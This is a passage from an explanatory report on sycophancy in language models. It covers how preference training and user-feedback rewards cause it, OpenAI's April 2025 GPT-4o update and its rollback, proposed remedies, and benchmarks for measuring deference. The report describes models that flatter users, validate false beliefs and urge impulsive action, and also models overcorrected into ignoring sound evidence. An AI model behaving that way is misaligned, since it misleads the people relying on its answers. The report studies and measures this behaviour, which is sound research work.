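Nearly all the increase in social sycophancy came from the example answers. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. This shifts some responsibility from raters to developers, who choose the example answers.

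However, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3, one of the same models, gave in to users more than twice as often after preference training. That paper used a different test, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Yao and colleagues suggest another reason for the mixed findings. How often a model changes its answer depends on how strongly the user's claim moves it and how firmly it held the answer, and they found that the later stages of training mainly affect the firmness. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 30 models through 741 stages of training and found that later training could make them more or less likely to give in.

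The OLMo 3 result also shows that preference training can make a model more sycophantic even if nobody prefers flattery. OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Sycophancy increased most when the pairs were chosen to contrast the output of two models, and the increase depended on how sycophantic those two models were. The trained model seems to have become more sycophantic by learning from answers that looked ordinary. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that removing 30,000 suspect pairs from the data reduced the problem only slightly, so developers can't rely on finding and deleting answers that look like flattery.

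### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, partly because OpenAI had changed its reward signals.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the Model Spec and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

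The earlier formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal puts the correct answer 0.4 ahead, user feedback puts the agreeable wrong answer 0.4 ahead, and the penalty weight is 0.1. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the correct answer leads by 0.16, and the wrong answer's share falls from 10% to about 2%. If the main signal has only 40% of the weight, the wrong answer leads by 0.08, and its share rises to about 20%. The numbers are invented, but they show that changing the balance between two signals can reverse the effect of training even if neither signal changes.

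OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, but the same kind of approval had helped to distort the training, so it was poor evidence that the training had gone well. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

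By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first report, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second report announced changes to how OpenAI approves a release:

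- It would include tests for sycophancy in its release process.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even when results from users were good.
- Some users would be able to volunteer to test updates before launch.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These reports are OpenAI's own account, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It did not publish tests that reversed the changes one at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. Long-term satisfaction is also an imperfect replacement for short-term feedback, because users may not notice that an answer was false.

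### Changing what training rewards

One remedy is to have a model grade answers against written principles, so that training depends less on which answer someone likes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tried a simple version in 2023, adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation before Claude 2's reward model scored it. The highest-scoring answers were less sycophantic than those chosen without the request.

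The result of training depends on which principles the grader applies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a catalogue of 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with grading criteria that either emphasised or suppressed each value. After 1,000 training steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. That is a modest effect for values selected as likely to encourage sycophancy, and values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, a developer who wants an assistant to be supportive should probably state in the grading criteria that support can include correcting someone.

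A developer can also use a program to check answers, such as solutions to maths problems or computer code, and reward the correct ones. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mechanism in the worked example favours accuracy, and the wrong answer almost disappears. But ordinary training of this kind doesn't seem to reduce sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which received this training after preference training. Their sycophancy scores rose in five of six comparisons, mostly by a small amount, although OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

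This training was not aimed at sycophancy, so the result doesn't show that a targeted version would fail. A developer could add a user's stated belief to each problem, right in some cases and wrong in others, and still reward only the correct answer. This would create an incentive to check the belief. This approach can't cover questions without a checkable answer, such as whether the user who hid their job loss did the right thing.

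Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose correcting the reward directly. They calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. In the worked example, subtracting 0.41 from the reward of the agreeable wrong answer would cancel its advantage and keep its share at 10%. A developer has to know which prompts contain a false belief, because otherwise the penalty would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. The penalty also leaves in place any sycophancy the model had already learned, which matters if Yang and colleagues are right about the earlier stages.

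### Training on examples of pushback

Another remedy is to write artificial conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer and the assistant politely keeps it. These are easy to produce in large numbers because a developer can start from questions with known answers. But if the user in the examples is always wrong, a model can get a perfect score in training by never changing its answer.

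In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models for this side effect. They measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one without evidence, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after reading a reference note that supported the right one. They then used DPO to train each model on examples of resisting pressure, examples of accepting evidence, or both. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, on fact-checking questions (EX-FEVER) and maths problems (AQuA).

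| Training examples | EX-FEVER: gives in to pressure | EX-FEVER: accepts evidence | AQuA: gives in to pressure | AQuA: accepts evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −25.9 | −18.3 |
| Accepting evidence | +4.2 | −12.5 | +11.7 | +15.0 |
| Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Before training, Llama corrected roughly 80% of its wrong answers on the fact-checking questions when it read the note. After it learned to resist pressure, it corrected only about a quarter. A developer who measured only how often the model gave in would have counted the training as a success.

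On the maths problems, acceptance fell by 18.3 points when the explanation came as a reference note, but by 53.2 points when the user presented the same explanation as their own view. The model seems to have learned to discount users even when they gave a good argument. This would be a serious fault in an assistant, since users often have to supply the evidence themselves. For example, the assistant could dismiss a pharmacist's explanation of a drug interaction as readily as a claim made with no explanation.

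Training on both kinds of example helped but did not fully solve the problem. On the fact-checking questions, Llama gave in less often and kept its ability to accept evidence. On the maths problems, it accepted more evidence but also gave in more often. Across four sets of questions, a trade-off remained on one set each for Llama-3.1 and Gemma, two for Llama-3.2 and three for Qwen3. Ma and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off when they trained the models to imitate the good answers instead of using DPO.

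This side effect does not always occur. On a set of questions about obscure people and things, training Llama-3.1 to resist pressure cut the rate at which it gave in by 41.9 percentage points and raised the rate at which it accepted the reference note by 9.6 points. Qwen3 gave in only 17.1% of the time on average before training, and training it to resist pressure made it give in more often on all four sets of questions. Developers should therefore check that a model gives in too often before training it to resist.

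### Changing small parts of a network

Retraining a whole model can affect abilities unrelated to sycophancy, so some researchers try to change only the parts involved. The pruning experiment described earlier, which set 1,000 weights to zero, made two models less sycophantic but also less responsive to reliable corrections. Ma and colleagues' analysis of their own models suggests why this is hard to avoid. For each model, they identified the 50 neurons that contributed most to giving in and the 50 that contributed most to accepting evidence. On one set of questions, the two groups shared between 32 and 45 neurons.

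They also tried *steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it answers, without retraining it. The pattern for giving in to pressure resembled the pattern for accepting evidence, so they removed their shared part before steering. Even then, only 10 of 36 settings improved the response to evidence without making the model give in more, up from 5. With the best setting, Gemma gave in 10.3 points less often and accepted the reference note 6.2 points more often. Developers should expect smaller gains in practice, because this was the best of several attempts on one set of questions.

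The evidence on newer models concerns instructions rather than training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested system prompts telling the four newer models in their study not to defer to the user. The prompts mentioned only the user, but the models also became less willing to follow experts, textbooks and tools. The more a prompt reduced deference to the user, the more it tended to reduce deference to these better sources, with a correlation of 0.87. Some of the lost deference had been useful, because the suggestions were often correct. Telling a model to require evidence before changing its answer might do less damage than telling it not to agree with users, but a developer would have to measure deference to both users and better sources to find out.

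## Testing whether a model weighs preferences properly

When Ma and colleagues trained models to resist pressure, some also became worse at accepting good evidence. A test therefore has to measure both how often a model gives in to pressure and how often it changes its answer in response to good evidence.

### Setting up a test

Suppose a developer wants to know how much weight a model gives to the statin user's conviction. The developer could ask "Do statins prevent heart attacks?" many times with no opinion attached, to find out what the model normally says and how much its answers vary. It could then make one change at a time:

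1. Add the user's stance, "I'm convinced they do" in some runs and "I'm convinced they don't" in others, and keep every other word the same.
2. Add a reply from the user. If the model's answer was right, the user objects with a bad reason or none. If it was wrong, the user corrects it with a good reason, such as a trial result.
3. Continue for several turns, sometimes repeating an objection and sometimes adding a new argument.
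4. Score what the answer claims separately from how warmly it is worded.

The developer also needs a control in which the user only asks for the answer again, because models sometimes change their answers without any objection. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on arithmetic problems. Without a control, a tester would count those changes as giving in.

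According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), Dubois and colleagues found that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's message is a question instead of an assertion. A tester who compares "Do statins work?" with "I'm convinced statins don't work" has changed both the stance and the type of sentence, so either could explain a difference in the model's answers.

Testing over several turns is useful because some models hold out once and then give in. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) describes a test that records the turn at which each of 17 models abandons its position. Within a family of models, the larger ones were less sycophantic, by up to 81.4%. A model that gives in to the fifth repeat of an objection has probably made a mistake, because repetition adds so little evidence, but changing its answer on the fifth turn is not a mistake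 if the user has just supplied a good argument.

Tone needs its own score because people associate warmth with sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* had 877 people rate conversations between users and chatbots, and found three components of sycophancy: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Conversations rated as more sycophantic were consistently rated as more empathetic too, and people tended to like excitement but dislike obsequiousness. If a tester combined tone and content into one rating, a kind and accurate correction of the statin user could look worse than a cold one.

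### Flip rate and selectivity

The most common measure is the flip rate, or how often a model changes its answer after an objection. Suppose two models each receive 100 unjustified objections to right answers and 100 justified corrections of wrong ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Changes after 100 unjustified objections | 10 | 30 |
| Changes after 100 justified corrections | 20 | 90 |
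| Flip rate over all 200 | 15% | 60% |
| Selectivity | 10 points | 60 points |

Model A looks far better on flip rate, but it ignores 80 of the 100 justified corrections. Selectivity takes this into account:

selectivity = share changed after justified corrections − share changed after unjustified objections

A model that never changes its answer and one that always does both have a selectivity of zero. The two rates used to calculate selectivity still matter, though. A model that changes 0 and 60 answers has the same selectivity as one that changes 40 and 100, but a hospital might reasonably prefer the first.

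Which model ends up more accurate depends on how often its first answers are right. Call that share p, and suppose that users challenge every answer and that every justified correction a model accepts leads it to the right answer. The final accuracy is then

A: 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

B: 0.7p + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − 0.2p

The two models are equally accurate when p = 0.7/0.9, or about 78%. Model A is more accurate only if more than 78% of first answers are right, because there are then few mistakes to correct and many right answers to keep.

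Real users don't challenge every answer, and they presumably challenge wrong ones more often. If they object to 50% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, as in the earlier invented example, the break-even point rises to about 95%. Even a fairly accurate assistant would then do better with B's habits, provided users who object to wrong answers give good reasons.

The rate at which models change their answers doesn't show whether the changes were improvements. In an older study, *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases, with 43.52% of cases changing to a right answer and 14.66% to a wrong one. Plain rebuttals produced the most changes to right answers, while rebuttals with citations produced the most changes to wrong ones. *SycEval* classed both kinds of change as sycophancy, which is reasonable if a model is only following the user,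 but they have opposite consequences for the user.

*SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) directly measures selectivity, meaning whether a model accepts correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The benchmark contains 600 multiple-choice items in eight subjects and at three levels of difficulty. A simulated user expresses doubt, appeals to authority or suggests a specific wrong answer, each in three wordings. The benchmark also includes correct suggestions. Sinha found large differences among seven widely used assistants, and models that were more willing to change their answers were not necessarily more selective. The 600 items come from only 272 distinct questions, so the results are less certain than they would be with 600 independent questions.

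Researchers at a Singapore university and the country's science agency, A*STAR, took a similar approach in DuET-PD, which the agency describes as a kind of debate simulator. Over several turns, a simulated user tries either to correct a model or to mislead it on factual and safety questions.

### What else a flip rate hides

Even a flip rate for unjustified objections alone can be hard to interpret. Huang and Zhang examined this with about 760,000 short replays of conversations on eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each replay contains a question, an answer the model has already given, one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control is identical except that it leaves out the user's line. For N questions,

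effect of a line = (1/N) × Σ (share of changed answers with the line − share without it)

In one set of tests, the models judged 240 short first-person accounts of everyday conduct. In some lines, the user gave the opposite verdict as an opinion, and in others the user disputed the answer without naming an alternative. The table shows the effects in percentage points for the four models with the clearest contrast.

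| Model | After a fairly confident opposite opinion | After a mild dispute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 | +4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 | +4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 | +21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 | +15.2 |

Of the four models, Sonnet 4.6 looks steadiest in tests that use only opinions, and Sonnet 5 looks steadiest in tests that use only disputes. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between an opinion line and a dispute line was −0.01, compared with 0.82 between opinion lines and 0.88 between dispute lines. So testers can learn little from one kind of pushback about how a model handles the other.

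The measured effect also depends on the choice of questions. Huang and Zhang asked each model every moral question 21 times to see how settled its judgement was. Opinions moved the models nearly 40 points more on questions where their own answers varied than on questions where all 21 agreed. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten least settled questions, compared with 25.5 overall. Part of this difference is reasonable, since even weak evidence should tip an evenly balanced judgement. But Sonnet 5 also moved by 17.5 points on the questions it had answered the same way every time. Most questions were of that kind, so they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most.

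Claude Opus 5's answers didn't measurably change on any of these questions, however unsettled its judgement was. This may be stubbornness rather than good judgement, since the model also rejected most suggestions from credible sources in Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's tests.

Arithmetic problems show more clearly why a flip rate alone isn't enough, because a tester can check whether each change was an improvement. When the user gave an opposite opinion without reasons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51.1 percentage points more often than right ones. After a mild dispute, the gap was 65.2 points. The objection usually prompted it to redo the calculation. Written working appeared in 15% of its replies without an objection and in 70% to 91% under most of the polite objections, where the great majority of replies with working ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer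 without recalculating. After an opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. In the Bayesian calculation, rechecking was also the best response to a bare objection, so Sonnet 4.6's changes are a strength, and judging it by flip rate alone would wrongly count them as a fault.

A model's earlier text also affects whether it changes its answer. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 calculations with a planted error, along with the resulting wrong answer. The model was less likely to abandon that answer after a dispute than if it had seen the answer alone. On the moral questions, adding a rationale to a model's verdict made it only 3.1 points less likely to give in on average. Filler text saying that the model had thought carefully, but containing no argument, had much of the same effect.

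The answer format can also distort the result. Under pressure, models became more likely to say "no" whether the question was "Was the action wrong?" or "Was it acceptable?", even though "no" means opposite things in the two cases. If a benchmark uses only one of these questions, some of this shift toward "no" will look like a change of judgment, or will hide a real one. Huang and Zhang preferred to let models reply freely and end with a fixed line stating their verdict.

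Nine of the eleven models ran with little or no reasoning before answering, so they may do better in ordinary use. The tests also used only one line of pushback at a time, and only six models took the arithmetic test.

### Pander Score and the newest results

Assistants seldom answer with a plain "yes" or "no", so a model can be sycophantic without reversing its answer. If the statin user expresses a strong conviction, for example, the model might move from "statins clearly help" to "the evidence is mixed". *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures such partial shifts.

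They wrote 349 claims about health, history, politics, morality and other subjects, and had two models turn each claim into about 32 realistic user messages, some sceptical, some neutral and some credulous. Two AI judges then estimate how probable each user seems to think the claim is (v) and how probable each reply makes it sound (c). The judges imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and estimate what someone who sincerely wrote that text would pay for it. For each claim, the researchers fit the line

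logit(c) = α + β × logit(v)

where logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)] is the log-odds. The intercept, α, allows for the fact that some claims are more plausible than others. The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope, β, so a score of 20 means that the model's expressed belief moves about a fifth as far as the user's.

Suppose a model would normally consider a claim 50% likely, and one user seems 20% sure of it while another seems 80% sure. With a score of 28, the model would express about 40% confidence in the claim to the first user and 60% to the second. With a score of 70, it would express about 27% and 73%.

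This method scores the ordinary prose that users read, whereas BASIL asks models to state probabilities. Because the method treats any shift towards the user's view as unwarranted, Botas and colleagues chose claims on which users are unlikely to have information the model lacks, and removed messages that contained new evidence.

The tests, run in August 2026, covered 18 models. The table gives results for six of the flagship models. In conversational prompts the user discusses the claim, and in instructional prompts the user assigns a task that assumes the claim is true.

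| Model | Conversational score | Instructional score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 |

All 18 models scored higher on instructions. A model that would correct the statin user in conversation might therefore repeat the mistake when writing them a leaflet. Following a premise is often fine, such as when someone wants talking points for a debate, so the instructional score includes only requests where the truth clearly matters. In one example, a doctor asserts that a patient is at no serious risk and asks for a report recommending discharge. A model can often complete such a task and still point out the doubtful premise. When asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health claim, Fable 5 wrote it with a corrected figure, while Grok 4.6 repeated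 the exaggeration.

These results are independent because the researchers work at Sophron Research and Transluce, not at companies whose models they tested. Huang and Zhang's results are also independent. Readers should not mix such scores with those that developers publish about their own models, because a developer chooses its own prompts, graders and settings, and may use a different scale.

The rankings are more reliable than the exact scores. Every model's conversational score was 8 to 22 points higher on messages written by GPT-5.4-mini than on those written by Gemini 3 Flash. Fable 5's score near zero could therefore be an average of slight deference on one set and slight contrariness on the other. Fable 5 also returned nothing for 978 of the 11,172 messages, far more than any other model. However, the rankings barely changed when the researchers used only messages to which all the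 flagship models gave usable replies.

Botas and colleagues acknowledge that a stubborn model could score close to zero too, so a developer should also test whether the model accepts good corrections.

### SWAY

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid AI judges altogether. They add a sentence to a question that nudges the model towards an answer, then replace it with a sentence that nudges the model the other way. One pair is "I'm certain OP is the asshole" and "I'm certain OP is not the asshole", where OP is the author of a post on r/AmITheAsshole. This resembles the test in ELEPHANT in which Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) retell a conflict from the other person's side, but it changes only one sentence. The score is

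S = log₁₀ [(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

where P₊ is how often the model gives a chosen answer when nudged towards it, P₋ is how often it gives that answer when nudged away from it, and τ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means that the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means that the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it.

Bhalla and Gligorić tested six models on 500 items from each of three datasets: moral conflicts, comparisons of two answers, and debate questions. On the moral conflicts, Mistral Large 3 had the highest average score (0.52) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the lowest (0.13). Scores generally rose with the certainty of the nudge, and commands such as "Consider that it's certainly A" had the most consistent effect. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to move slightly away from the user's view on debate questions.

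One weakness of the formula is that the score depends on which answer the tester counts. If a model says "yes" 80% of the time when nudged towards it and 40% when nudged away, S is 0.30. It then says "no" 60% of the time when nudged towards "no" and 20% when nudged away, so counting "no" gives an S of 0.48 for the same behaviour.

The score also becomes arbitrary if a model never gives the chosen answer when nudged away from it. With 500 items, the score can't exceed about 2.7 unless this happens, but Mistral reached 5.97 in one condition. That value depends almost entirely on τ, which the researchers set at one millionth. If τ were one thousandth, the score would have been about 3. A few such extremes can dominate an average, so it would be useful to report the plain percentages as well.

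Bhalla and Gligorić also tried two ways to reduce sycophancy on the debate questions. Telling models "Do not be sycophantic" worked unreliably. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic, and pushed Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 into disagreeing with users too readily. The other method gives the model ten worked examples and has it go through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's sentence suggests.
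2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Give the answer it would give if it ignored the user's assumption.
5. Weigh these and give a final answer.

The five steps brought most scores close to zero. For the most certain nudges, Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02. Haiku 4.5 became more contrary, and Gemma 3 4B still followed users somewhat. In a separate check, run only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model still responded to real evidence while using the five steps. The ordinary tests limited answers to a single token, roughly one word, whereas the five steps gave models room to reason, so some of the improvement may come from thinking before answering rather than from imagining the opposite suggestion.

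### Respecting decisions, rules and values

A model can resist false beliefs and still take decisions away from its users. Sturgeon and colleagues built HumanAgencyBench (2025) to test how well assistants support people's control over their own lives. It covers six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. Language models write the test messages and grade the replies.

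The assistants gave low to moderate support overall. Anthropic's models did best on average but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, which an overall score would not show. People may also disagree about what counts as manipulation. An assistant that argued with users about their values, as in the Emanuels' deliberative model, could lose marks for conduct that some doctors consider ideal.

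Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues built SpecEval (2025) to check whether models follow their developers' published rules. It extracts the rules, generates prompts to test each one, and uses the developer's own models to judge the replies. This is a deliberately low bar, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when that developer's models are the judges. The researchers tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 rules and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. These tests predate OpenAI's 2026 revisions. Testing OpenAI's rule on flattery would take pairs of prompts, one that only hints that the user wants agreement and one that explicitly asks for it, because the correct replies may differ.

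Neither benchmark directly tests the rule that a user's values should change a recommendation but not the facts behind it, and no other established benchmark seems to. A tester could build a simple test from the statin message by asking for both an estimate of the benefit and a recommendation, then changing one part of the message at a time.

| Change to the message | Estimated benefit over ten years | Recommendation |
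|---|---|---|
| "I don't mind daily pills" becomes "I hate daily pills" | Stays at about 3 in 100 | Moves towards refusing |
| The user adds "I'm convinced statins prevent nothing" | Stays at about 3 in 100 | Stays the same |
| The reported risk falls from 12% to 4% | Falls to about 1 in 100 | Moves towards refusing |

If the estimated benefit shrinks when the user hates pills, the model has counted the dislike twice. If the recommendation never changes, the model is ignoring the user's values, even if its facts are correct. A model that always told the user to ask a doctor would fail the second column of results, and would pass the first only if it also gave the estimate. The tester would need to run each version many times, and would also need to test values other than a dislike of pills, since a model could learn to handle this one example.

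### When an AI grades the answers

Many of these tests rely on AI graders, which can read thousands of replies cheaply. But a grader may have picked up the same habits in training as the models it assesses. A grader that favors agreeable answers could overlook flattery, and one that defers to confident users could accept their mistakes as facts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports a concern in earlier research that testers typically use automated judges without checking whether their ratings match what people perceive as sycophancy.

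Botas and colleagues checked their judges against human ratings. The judges' ratings had a correlation with the typical human rating of 0.77 for replies and 0.83 for users' messages. On replies, the judges also predicted the consensus of the other raters better than a single person did (0.72 against 0.51). However, rating a reply in terms of bets is difficult, and only 45% of the human ratings of replies passed both attention checks. The researchers kept only those that passed, but even careful raters may find agreeable answers more convincing than they should.

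They also compared the judges with each other. Used alone, GPT-5.4-mini gave every model a higher instructional score than Gemini 3 Flash did, by 6 to 34 points. The models' rankings changed little between judges, including when Claude Sonnet 5, from a third company, replaced the original judges on a sample. This makes it unlikely that a judge favours its own company's models. It can't rule out a bias that all three judges share, which could shift every model's score without changing the order.

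The judge is shown the user's message along with the reply it rates for the Pander Score, which could bias the rating. If the judge rates the same reply as more confident when the user's message is confident, the slope will be too steep. A tester could check for this by pairing one fixed reply with a sceptical message and then with a credulous one. The judge should give the reply the same rating both times.

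Testers can avoid graders by using multiple-choice questions or fixed verdicts, but Huang and Zhang's results show that the format changes how models behave. For longer answers, such as those about the statin trials, a grader could compare each factual claim with a reference that people have checked, and rate tone in a separate pass. For the user who hid their job loss, people would first have to agree on which considerations a good answer should include. A grader could then check whether the reply mentions the partner's interests, and wouldn't have to decide how much blame the user deserves.
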